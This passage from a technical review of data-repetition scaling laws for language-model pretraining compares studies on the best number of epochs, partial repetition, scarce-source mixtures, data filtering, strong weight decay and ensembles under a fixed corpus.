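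**A corpus that grows with the model.** When the number of unique tokens per parameter (U/N) is fixed, z changes only because embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models. Chai and Xiong trained seven models, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the lowest loss came after 3.7 to 4.4 epochs, with no consistent decline as the models grew. On GitHub code, the best number of epochs fell from 3.1 to 2.5. Both changes are small compared with the fourfold fall on a fixed corpus.

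When the number of processed tokens per parameter (D/N) and the pattern of repetition are fixed, z again changes only through the embeddings. The models in this experiment had 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters and processed 20 tokens per parameter, half of which came from a subset repeated eight times. The largest model's excess loss was a third smaller than the smallest model's on web text and a fifth smaller on code.

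The two 2023 studies are compatible because they set corpus size differently. Xue and colleagues gave every model the same corpus, so z at 256 epochs rose with model size, from about 470 for the smallest model to 5,300 for the largest. Muennighoff and colleagues enlarged the corpus with the model, so z at four epochs stayed near 0.6 for all three sizes. Xue's values are far above the Chai and Xiong grid, which ends at about 100, so the formula can explain the direction of Xue's result but not the amount of damage.

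### Runs with the same counts but different losses

Two runs with the same N, U and R can end with different losses if the text comes in a different order. Chai and Xiong compared three orders for the same 1 billion tokens. Reordering sections of the corpus within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01 bpb, but repeating each section several times in a row raised it by up to 0.46 bpb.

The value of repetition also depends on the type of text. In one experiment, a 59-million-parameter model was trained separately on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources. Training for four or eight epochs helped on every source. After 16, the loss on GitHub code had risen 0.16 bpb above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen at all. Loss generally worsened faster on text with a less varied mix of tokens, so an epoch limit measured on prose may be too high for code.

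Splitting the text into tokens differently on each pass makes repetition less exact. Doing so lowered the loss of a 45-million-parameter model by 0.154 bpb at 16 epochs but raised it by 0.010 bpb at four epochs, when the model was not yet overfitting much.

### A law in which η falls with more text

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion about model size. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens from Dolma-3, a collection of text for language-model training. They kept the effective-data formula but let its constant K_U, which sets the most that repetition can add, change with model size and corpus size:

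η = K_U / (R − 1) × [1 − e^(−(R−1)/K_U)]

K_U = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

K is about 56,000. Multiplying η by the D − U repeated tokens recovers the effective-data formula, which still has a limit of 1 + K_U times the corpus. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, K_U is about 8 for a 100-million-parameter model and about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model. Letting K_U vary reduced the typical error on repeated-data runs left out of the fit from 2.8% to 2.0% of the loss.

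Both exponents are negative, so η falls as models grow and as unique tokens per parameter increase. In the Chai and Xiong grid, η instead rises with tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong count processed tokens and Qin and colleagues count unique ones, but the two ratios are proportional for a given number of epochs, so the results conflict.

Chai and Xiong propose two reasons, one of which is Qin and colleagues' method. Qin and colleagues fit a formula to fresh-text runs and infer η from the loss of each repeated run, so any error in the formula appears as a change in η. Where the loss curve is flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bpb is enough to change η a lot. When Chai and Xiong inferred η from a fitted formula on their own grid, the rise with tokens per parameter disappeared and no consistent trend replaced it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that the inferred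 η sometimes exceeds 1.

The constants in their fit are also sensitive to a few runs. They removed the 15 worst-fitting of the 356 runs, all 15 of them small models, and this changed the data exponent β from 0.30 to 0.44. The removal followed a standard procedure, but a change of that size in β alters how many fresh tokens correspond to a given loss.

The other proposed reason is regularisation. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, up to 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none. Strong weight decay limits overfitting, which hurts most when text is scarce, so it could raise η at low tokens per parameter and flatten or even reverse the trend. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by comparing η from measured curves with and without tuned weight decay.

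I find the measured curves more convincing for models trained without weight decay, since they show the rise directly.

 For models trained with tuned weight decay, the trend remains open.

### How many epochs a larger model should get

The laws can be compared by enlarging a model tenfold and keeping the number of epochs the same.

| Corpus | Four-constant penalty | Excess loss from z | Effective data with a varying K_U |
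|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Penalty × 22 | Excess loss × 12 | K_U almost unchanged |
| Grows tenfold | Penalty × 3.1 | Excess loss unchanged | K_U falls by 61% |

In the law of Qin and colleagues, the two exponents almost cancel for a fixed corpus, so K_U depends mainly on corpus size. This is hard to reconcile with the measurements on a fixed corpus, where the best number of epochs fell from about 15 to under 4 as the model grew. But the exponents have wide uncertainty ranges, so the cancellation may be an accident of the fit.

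The evidence is weaker when the corpus grows with the model. The four-constant penalty of Lovelace and colleagues then rises with model size, but not under strong weight decay. In a separate experiment on mixed text, Chai and Xiong found that larger models had a smaller penalty at the same z. In direct measurements at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs changed little with model size on web text and fell slightly on code.

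The practical advice differs accordingly:

- Chai and Xiong advise fewer epochs for a larger model only if the corpus stays the same.
- Lovelace and colleagues advise that, beyond a certain compute budget on a fixed corpus, developers should enlarge the model and cut the number of epochs.
- Qin and colleagues advise fewer epochs as either the model or the number of tokens per parameter grows. They recommend four epochs only for models of about 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter.

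The last recommendation extrapolates to a model five times the size of the largest one Qin and colleagues trained. It also depends on an arbitrary cut-off, because an effective-data law has no best number of epochs. They chose the number that achieves 90% of the possible gain.

Muennighoff's largest four-epoch run, which ended about 0.012 nats above the run on fresh text, offers a check on all of these laws, since its 8.7 billion parameters are well beyond the models used to fit them. The laws predict the following gaps, taking four bytes per token to convert from bpb:

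| Law | Predicted gap, nats per token |
|---|---|
| One-constant penalty | 0.014 |
| Four-constant penalty | 0.038 |
| Excess loss from z | 0.032 |
| Effective data with a varying K_U | 0.040 |
| Measured | 0.012 |

Three of the four laws overstate the harm from repeating text by about a factor of three, while the simplest law's estimate is close. One run is not enough to show that the simplest law is right, and Muennighoff's models used dropout, which reduces overfitting. Still, the result is a reason not to cut epochs for large models based on laws fitted to small ones.

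The loss penalty per unit of z also varies greatly between experiments. It is about 0.056 nats in the Chai and Xiong grid, 0.023 in the runs of Lovelace and colleagues with ordinary weight decay, and 0.003 in their one-constant fit to Muennighoff's runs. The variable z carries over between studies much better than its coefficient does, so a developer would need to measure the coefficient for each training recipe.

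### What a second epoch says about the value of new text

In the Chai and Xiong grid, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, so most of the improvement from doubling the text in a single pass comes from the extra training. In their direct comparison on a model with 59 million parameters, a second pass over 1, 2 or 4 billion tokens gave 98%, 95% and 100%, respectively, of the gain from doubling the fresh text. With 1 billion tokens from each of five sources, the second pass gave 98% to 101% of that gain.

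New text matters more when the increase is larger. The next table compares four epochs on 1 billion tokens with one epoch on 4 billion, which takes the same compute. Losses are in bits per byte (bpb).

| Parameters | 1B tokens, once | 1B tokens, four times | 4B tokens, once | Share of the gain from extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59M | 1.134 | 1.067 | 1.061 | 91% |
| 252M | 1.084 | 1.007 | 0.996 | 87% |
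| 511M | 1.095 | 0.994 | 0.979 | 87% |
| 1B | 1.070 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 79% |

The share that needed new text rises from 9% for the smallest model to 21% for the largest, because a larger model exhausts a fixed corpus sooner. Each figure comes from single runs, and the one-epoch loss of the 511-million-parameter model looks unusually high, which inflates its gains. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, which used tuned, strong weight decay, also found that a smaller corpus hurt larger models more.

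A developer therefore cannot assume that each further doubling of the number of epochs will work as well as the second epoch did. Replacing the latest doubling of the corpus with a second pass does little harm, but replacing two doublings takes four epochs, and replacing four takes 16. In the 1-billion-parameter model above, 16 epochs on 1 billion tokens gave a loss of 1.089, worse than the 1.070 it reached after one epoch.

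## Corpora in which only part of the text is repeated

Developers often train several times on the sources they value most and once on everything else, much as DeepMind did with Wikipedia when it trained Chinchilla. Some text also repeats because deduplication filters miss copies of the same page.

Two more quantities describe such runs. Let f be the share of processed tokens that comes from the repeated source, and U_s the number of unique tokens in that source. The model then passes over the source

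R_s = fD / U_s

times, and the whole run contains

U = D × (1 − f + f/R_s)

unique tokens. If f is 10%, U lies between 90% and 100% of D, however often the source repeats. Researchers can therefore change the pattern of repetition a great deal while N, D and U stay almost the same.

### A small subset repeated many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models with up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens appeared only once and the other 10% came from a repeated subset. They varied the size of this subset, so the 10% could be, for example, 1% of the data seen 10 times or 0.01% seen 1,000 times.

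The damage was greatest between these extremes. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was repeating a subset of 100 million tokens, 0.1% of the data, 100 times. The model's held-out loss was nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model trained on fresh text, so the repetition had about the same effect as halving the model's size. Leaving out a tenth of the text would have done far less harm. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that cutting 100 billion tokens to 90 billion raises the loss by less than 0.01 nats. Halving the model raises it by about 0.2 nats, according to Hernandez and colleagues' rough figures.

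The same figures suggest why. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a 400-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.2, and text that a model has memorised completely has a loss of 0. If memorising the repeated tenth uses up half the model's capacity, the average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Training minimises that average, so it can favour memorisation even though predictions on all other text get worse. The damage is smaller when the subset is too large to memorise in a few repetitions, or so small that memorising it takes little capacity. It peaked where the training loss on the repeated subset approached zero, so developers can treat a loss near zero on repeated text as a warning sign.

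Average loss understates the harm to some skills. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated data, at the most harmful number of repeats, the loss rose as if the model were 1.15 times smaller, but the model's ability to continue a passage that appeared several times in its input fell as if it were three times smaller. The repetition also weakened induction heads, which are pairs of attention components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it.

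All of these models processed 100 billion tokens, so the small ones had far more text per parameter than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead increased the number of training tokens with model size. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter, again with 10% repeated tokens. The loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repeats. The peak came at about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for the largest.

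They expressed the damage as lost compute by estimating how much compute a run on fresh text would need to reach the same loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, the worst repeat count wasted the equivalent of 33% of the largest model's compute and 19% of the smallest's. Dropping the repeated tokens would have saved 10% of the compute, so at the peak, including them was worse than leaving them out. The conversion relies on a curve through only six runs, so the percentages are less certain than the existence of the peak.

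The worst repeat count fell almost in inverse proportion to model size:

worst R_s ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^−0.96

Extended to 10 billion parameters, the formula puts the peak at about six repeats, which would make ordinary reuse of a good source risky. But 10 billion parameters is 29 times the size of the largest model in the study, and by about 60 billion the formula puts the peak at a single pass, which involves no repetition. Hernandez and colleagues themselves extrapolated that two repeats could harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they held the training text at 100 billion tokens and expected longer training to soften the effect.

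### Repeated meaning

Two documents can repeat the same information in different words. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat such pairs as duplicates. They calculated how training on each of 1,000 web documents would change a model's parameters, then did the same for translations of the documents into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, the changes from a document and its translation were often no more similar in direction than the changes from two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, the changes from a document and its translation were clearly aligned.

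Near-duplicates also become more common as a corpus grows. Kazdan and colleagues compared about 190 million documents from an already deduplicated web corpus. As the sample grew, the similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour rose predictably up to about a million documents, then much faster beyond 10 million. In a corpus of synthetic text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that sample size.

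Their theory expresses the effect as a smaller effective corpus. If a model trains on n documents that cover K distinct meanings, and ρ is the similarity of the updates from two documents with the same meaning, the documents are worth about

n / (1 + ρn/K)

independent ones. Suppose that 10 million documents cover 1 million meanings. They are worth 5 million independent documents to a model with ρ = 0.1, but only 1.7 million to one with ρ = 0.5. The count of unique tokens, U, therefore overstates the variety of a corpus, and by more for a stronger model.

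Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to test this directly, so they used exact copies as a worst case. They drew documents at random, with repeats, from fixed pools, and trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. Small models did nearly as well as on fresh text, but the penalty rose quickly with model size. Much of that rise would occur with any repeated corpus, because larger models processed more tokens from the same pool. The number of epochs and the parameters per unique token both grew in proportion to N, so z grew roughly as N².

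### How the repeats are spread

Chai and Xiong studied milder repetition, up to 32 passes over a subset. They trained models of 45 million parameters on about 18 tokens per parameter of web pages, code or books, using nine combinations of f and R_s. Every combination gave a higher loss than fresh text from the same source. The excess loss followed

excess loss ∝ f^1.63 × z_s^0.53

where z_s is z calculated for the subset alone, (R_s − 1)N/U_s. At a fixed z_s, doubling the repeated share roughly triples the cost. Repeating a subset among fresh text still did much less harm than repeating a whole corpus: the whole-corpus formula, multiplied by f, overstated the cost about fourfold. In a separate experiment at 20 tokens per parameter, filling half the budget with text seen twice raised the loss by at most 0.004 bpb in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

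For the same U and D, it is slightly better to repeat a larger part of the text fewer times. U is 75% of D both when half the tokens come from a subset seen twice and when a third come from a subset seen four times, but the loss was 0.004 bpb higher in the second case.

The spacing between repeats matters far more. Repeating each section of the corpus several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bpb. It also nearly removed the gap between the model's loss on training text and its loss on unseen text. The model was worse despite this small gap, which developers often take as a sign that a model is not overfitting.

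How much repetition is safe also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong's models overfitted faster on less varied text such as code. At 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, training for 12 epochs on web pages was still better than training for one, by 0.014 to 0.043 bpb, but on code it was worse by 0.16 to 0.25 bpb.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that the sources a model predicts best can be repeated the most, which seems to point the other way. They mixed code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text with fresh web text and repeated the specialised source one to seven times. The best number of passes was about five for mathematics and lower for the other three, and it correlated at −0.94 with the lowest loss on the source. But that correlation is based on only four domains. Each extra pass also replaced web text, so the best number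 of passes reflects both the benefit of a larger specialised share and the harm from repetition. Neither study supports setting a repetition limit for a new source from its loss or entropy alone.

### Reusing a scarce source on purpose

In most of these damage experiments, the repeated and fresh text came from the same corpus, so repeated text had no advantage over fresh text. But a developer who wants a model to predict German, and has little German text, must choose between repeating it and adding fresh English. Training on fresh English improves German prediction somewhat, but a tenth pass over the German text may improve it more.

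*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto et al., 2026) reports more than 2,000 runs in which only the scarce part of the text was repeated. Some mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English, and others used French, Swahili, mathematics or another scarce source. Loss on the scarce source was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes over it, far more than the usual limit of four. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German was 9.5% for a model of 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one of 539 million. Because the study trained on 100 tokens per parameter, both shares amount to about 20 passes over the German text.

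Their formula extends the effective-data formula to two sources:

D_eff = (1 − f)D + τ × U_s × [1 + K × (1 − e^(−(R_s−1)/K))]

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γf

L is the loss on the scarce source. The general text counts in full because it never repeats, while the scarce text counts for less with each pass. The constant τ measures how much a scarce token is worth relative to a general one, and γf is a penalty that grows with the scarce share. The formula applies to one model size, and a longer version adds N.

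When the researchers fitted the formula to the first half of each run and tested it on the second, it explained 95% of the weighted variation in loss on German, compared with 78% for a version that treated repeats as fresh text. When they fitted both versions to smaller models and predicted the largest one, the gap shrank to 65% against 59%. The mixtures chosen by the formula wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture, and those chosen by treating repeats as fresh wasted 88%. The researchers identified the best mixtures from snapshots of longer runs, which can rank mixtures wrongly.

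In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained a separate model to completion for each repeat count. They kept the scarce source at 100 million tokens and 80% of the mixture, so more passes also meant longer training. On mathematical text, the best count they tested was 16 passes for a 50-million-parameter model and eight for a 520-million-parameter model. For the larger model, cutting 16 passes to eight lowered the loss by 0.52 nats and halved the compute. Li and colleagues instead enlarged the source in proportion to the model, and the best count rose slightly with model size. This difference matches the pattern seen when a whole corpus is repeated, where larger models need fewer epochs mainly if the corpus stays the same.

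### Why small mixture experiments mislead

Developers usually choose the share of each source by testing mixtures in short runs. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) showed in *Repetition Mismatch* how this fails when one source is scarce. The number of passes over a source is R_s = fD/U_s, where f is its share of the mixture, D is the total number of training tokens and U_s is the number of unique tokens in the source. At the same share, a run with a sixteenth of the tokens therefore repeats the source a sixteenth as often, so it shows the benefit of the good text without the harm from repeating it.

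The scarce source was WikiText, about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, and the rest of the mixture was web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, or about five passes through it. For a run of 232 million tokens, the best mixture was 100% WikiText, because even that amounted to only two passes.

The problem can be reduced by shrinking the source along with the run. With a sixteenth of WikiText and a sixteenth of the tokens, each share of WikiText gives the same number of passes as in the full run. The best share found this way was within 10 percentage points of the best share for the full run. The method failed for a model with 30 million parameters, which did best with about 24 passes in the full run. A sixteenth of WikiText, about 7 million tokens, was too little for that model to learn from.

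Matching the passes mainly saves compute. Fitting a trend through several short runs of different lengths also worked, and for the largest model it was more accurate than the matched method once it used three or four lengths. But the three-length fit used 44% of the tokens in the full run and the four-length fit used 94%, compared with about 6% for a single matched length.

### A small clean corpus or a large rough one

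Filtering a corpus raises its quality but reduces U, so the filtered corpus repeats sooner. Goyal, Maini and colleagues tested this tradeoff in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) with models that match images to captions. They applied a standard filter to 128 million image-caption pairs and kept the best 10%. When training processed 128 million pairs, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million pairs, training on the unfiltered set gave better results. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times. The crossover could come at a different point for text, because this type of training compares every caption with many images.

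*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares language models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models at several sizes and many training lengths, and measured the loss on three other collections of text. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text never caught up with those trained on most of the filtered sets. At 330 million or more, they eventually beat the models trained on any of the five. Adding documents with shuffled words even improved large models.

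The larger the corpus, the more training unfiltered text needs to overtake filtered text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text filtered with RefinedWeb, which keeps 13%, after about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. A corpus 15 times larger needed about 150 times as many processed tokens. Mohri and colleagues project that the crossover for the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest current training run by their estimate. The projection is for a corpus 24,000 times larger than the one in their largest experiment. They acknowledge that developers with today's compute still have reason to filter.

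Sedova and colleagues compared sets made from the best 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of a web corpus, mixed with the rest. The best 5% gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, and the best 10% after that. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the best 10% and 2.80 with the best 1%, which had only 26 million tokens to repeat. Over shorter training, repeated text can still give better results than new text. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German language models, a model trained on a small, information-dense corpus stayed ahead on benchmarks of one trained on random text that was never repeated.

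### Estimating the worth of one new source

The value per token of a new source depends on how often the model will see it and on what text it replaces. Suppose a developer plans to train a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and could buy 200 million tokens of excellent text. Three training runs of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations each would give an estimate of that text's value.

| Run | New source, U_s | Passes, R_s | Share, f | General text, seen once |
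|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the source | 0 | – | 0% | 20B |
| Half the source | 100M | 10 | 5% | 19B |
| Whole source | 200M | 5 | 5% | 19B |

The difference in loss between the first and last runs is the gain from the whole source at that share. The difference between the last two is the gain from its second 100 million tokens, since those runs differ appreciably only in the number of unique tokens in the source. If that gain is small, buying more text of the same kind is unlikely to help much. Sedova and colleagues' runs on 50 million to 1 billion German tokens include comparisons of this sort, and the best loss on German fell steadily as the source grew.

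A test that uses less compute should keep f and R_s as planned by training on a sample of the source. If the model is smaller too, the source can shrink in proportion to it, which keeps D/N fixed. Li and colleagues found that the best number of passes changed little when D/N was fixed. If the source must stay the same size, one small model is a poor guide to the best repeat count for a larger model. Wang and Kanamori used loss curves from three small models to shortlist three of seven repeat counts. On medical and legal text, the shortlist included the best count for models of 200 million and 520 million parameters.

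The developer also has to decide which text to measure the loss on. Zhou, Sedova, Wang and their colleagues chose mixtures by the loss on the scarce domain itself, which favours giving that domain a large share. Hernandez and colleagues measured the loss on general text, where heavy repetition of a small subset did the most visible harm. Adding a source can lower the loss on its own domain but raise it on general text, so a developer who wants a better general model needs to measure both. If the new source mostly restates facts already in the web text, Kazdan and colleagues' results suggest that it will add less to a large model than a test on a small one indicates.

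## A fixed corpus with unlimited compute

A developer who cannot get more text may still have far more compute than one pass over the corpus needs. Some experiments therefore fix the number of unique tokens U, set no compute budget, and tune each recipe to minimize its held-out loss. Comparing the best results across corpus sizes shows how far extra compute could replace extra text.

Kim and colleagues at Stanford ran the main study of this kind. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text from DCLM, a large open collection. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this corpus suits a model of 10 million parameters, so the largest model was 140 times the recommended size.

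With the usual weight decay of 0.1, more compute soon stopped helping, because adding epochs or parameters led to overfitting. The models did best with only four to eight passes over the data, and making them about ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1. The best loss was 3.75.

### Stronger weight decay

At each update, weight decay shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the fraction is 0.01%, so a parameter that received no other changes would lose 1% of its value over 100 updates. At a decay of 3.2, it would lose 27%. Training therefore has to keep reinforcing anything the model is to retain. It frequently reinforces patterns that recur throughout the corpus, but it reinforces the details of a single passage only once per epoch.

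Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each model size, changing the settings until no further change helped. The best decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and every model could then use twice as many epochs.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best epochs at a decay of 0.1 | Best epochs at the best decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
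| 300M | 1.6 | 8 | 16 |
| 600M | 3.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.4B | 3.2 | 4 | 8 |

With these settings, larger models were always better. The losses followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The second term roughly halves each time the model doubles. It is about 0.17 for a model of 300 million parameters and 0.04 for one of 1.4 billion, so the loss approaches a limit of 3.43 however large the model becomes. That limit is the best this recipe can do with 200 million tokens. The fit uses three constants for only four model sizes, which is thin evidence for the exponent. The limit is on firmer ground, because the largest model was already close to it and repeating the runs with three random seeds moved it by at most 0.02.

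Strong weight decay hurts performance when text is plentiful. Lovelace and colleagues measured this effect by training similar grids of models at four decay settings, keeping the learning rate and all other settings constant. They then fitted their penalty law to each grid. In this law, the coefficient P measures the harm from repetition, and E is the fitted floor of the loss for a single pass.

| Weight decay | Overfitting coefficient, P | Floor, E |
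|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70%, while switching to a corpus of more educational web text changed it by only 5%. But in single-pass training, a decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. Strong decay therefore helps only if a model repeats its text enough for the reduced overfitting to outweigh this increase in loss.

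For a corpus of 250 million tokens, the law predicted a break-even point of about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Lovelace and colleagues checked this by using the law to choose models for each setting and training them. The table gives each model's size, number of epochs and perplexity (lower is better).

| Unique tokens | Compute | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 350M, 6 epochs: 23.38 | 350M, 6 epochs: 22.93 |
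| 250M | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.91 | 550M, 6 epochs: 21.66 |
| 250M | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3B, 2 epochs: 23.13 | 1B, 6 epochs: 20.34 |
| 500M | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.52 | 830M, 4 epochs: 18.75 |
| 500M | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5B, 2 epochs: 18.16 | 2.5B, 4 epochs: 16.63 |

On the smaller corpus, raising compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations lowered the loss by only 0.01 nats with the customary weight decay of 0.1, but by 0.12 nats with a weight decay of 1.0.

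The compute at which stronger decay becomes better rises quickly with corpus size. According to the fitted law, a decay of 1.0 overtakes 0.5 at 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations for 100 million tokens and at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for 400 million. Both are roughly 300 to 400 times the compute of a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter. Strong decay is therefore useful to developers who have far more compute than they would normally use for their amount of text. At 400 million tokens, a decay of 3.0 was never the best choice within the range of compute the study considered.

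The decay settings in the two studies are not directly comparable because the learning rates differ. Lovelace and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002, so a decay of 1.0 shrinks parameters by at most 0.02% per update. Kim's largest models used a decay of 3.2 and a learning rate of 0.001, so the same limit is 0.32%. A developer who copies a decay setting without the learning rate may get much weaker or stronger regularisation than intended.

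### Ensembles

Extra compute can also be used to train several models instead of a single large one. Kim and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same 200 million tokens and combined their predictions. The models differed in their random starting parameters and in the order of the text, and either difference alone gave most of the benefit.

The researchers combined the predictions by averaging the models' logarithmic scores for each token and rescaling the result so that the probabilities summed to one. For example, if there are only two possible next tokens and two models give the first one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, its combined probability is 0.75. Averaging tends to weaken errors that only one model makes while preserving patterns that all of them have learned.

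As the number of 300-million-parameter models in an ensemble grew, its loss approached a limit of 3.34. An ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. A developer with enough compute therefore gets a lower loss by training several moderately sized models than by training one huge one.

The best settings for a single model differ from the best settings for members of a large ensemble. Training members for more epochs with less weight decay made each one worse but improved the ensemble, lowering the limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues, drawing on earlier theory on ensembles, suggest that members that overfit slightly may learn different features of the text.

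Larger ensemble members also reduced the loss. With both the size and the number of members growing without limit, the estimated loss was 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the ordinary recipe. This estimate is less certain than the others because the researchers extrapolated twice, first to infinitely many members at each model size and then to infinitely large members.

The models with lower losses also did better on benchmarks. Kim and colleagues tested the models on three sets of questions about science and everyday physical reasoning, held out until they had finished choosing recipes. The best ensemble scored 9% higher on average than the best model trained with ordinary weight decay.

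### How much text the compute replaced

To express these gains in tokens, Kim and colleagues trained models with the ordinary recipe on four corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the best losses. They used the curve to estimate how many unique tokens the ordinary recipe would need to match a better recipe trained on 200 million. The better recipe's data efficiency is that estimate divided by 200 million.

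The fitted curves for all the recipes had floors between 1.89 and 1.96 and exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. With a rounded floor of 1.92, the ordinary recipe's loss of 3.75 is 1.83 above the floor and the ensemble limit of 3.17 is 1.25 above it, a ratio of 1.46. With a rounded exponent of 0.235, the ordinary recipe would need 1.46^(1/0.235), or about 5.1, times as much text to reach the ensemble limit, close to the published figure of 5.17.

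| Recipe on 200M tokens | Data efficiency | Matching corpus for the ordinary recipe | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best size and epochs | 1 | 200M | Trained model |
| Tuned weight decay, 1.4B parameters | 2.09 | 420M | Trained model |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited size | 2.29 | 460M | Extrapolation |
| Five models of 1.4B parameters | 3.75 | 750M | Trained ensemble |
| Unlimited members of unlimited size | 5.17 | 1.03B | Extrapolation |

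The ordinary recipe in the first row already repeats its text, so these gains come on top of what repetition provides. The best ordinary model, with 600 million parameters and four epochs, took about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. The 1.4-billion-parameter model with tuned decay took nearly five times as many. The ensemble of five took about 47 times as many as the best ordinary model, if its members trained for 16 epochs, as the researchers' rule for ensembles implies. Neither multiple includes the compute for finding the settings. So in trained models, 47 times the compute improved results as much as slightly less than four times the text would have.

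More text still helped under the better recipes. The exponents were nearly the same for all the recipes, so ten times the text would cut the loss above the floor by about 42% in each case. Starting from 200 million tokens, that would lower the loss by about 0.77 nats for the ordinary recipe and about 0.52 for the limit of the ensembles. In this fit, extra compute has the same effect as multiplying the corpus by a roughly constant factor. Kim and colleagues describe the fits as noisy, and nobody has checked that the factor stays constant for corpora of billions or trillions of tokens.

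A data-efficiency figure also depends on the baseline. The limit for ensembles is only a little over two times as efficient when compared with the recipe that uses tuned weight decay instead of the ordinary one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* describes the NanoGPT Slowrun as a public benchmark that gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens of web text and ranks entries by held-out loss, with no limit on compute. Q Labs, which runs the benchmark, has reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. That is about twice Kim's extrapolated figure, but the ratio means little unless both gains are measured against equally strong baselines.

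### More text is worth more to a larger model

These comparisons convert a gain into tokens for one corpus size at a time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* examines how the gain from new text changes with model size. The researchers trained five models, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens of DCLM. They tuned the number of epochs, weight decay and learning rate separately for each of the 20 combinations of model and corpus size. The best weight decay ranged from 3.2 for the largest model on the smallest corpus to 0.1 for the smallest model on the two largest corpora, which is consistent with the finding that strong decay helps only when the corpus is small relative to the model.

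More compute substantially lowered the loss without any new text. The largest model's loss was 5.30 after one pass over 100 million tokens and 3.34 after 16 passes with tuned settings. The question is how much further four times as much text would lower it.

Because the Chinchilla formula has separate terms for model size and amount of text, it predicts that more text helps models of every size equally. But in the experiments, the gap between models trained on each smaller corpus and those trained on the 400-million-token corpus widened steadily as the models grew.

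The researchers proposed a law, called SoftQ, that allows for this:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

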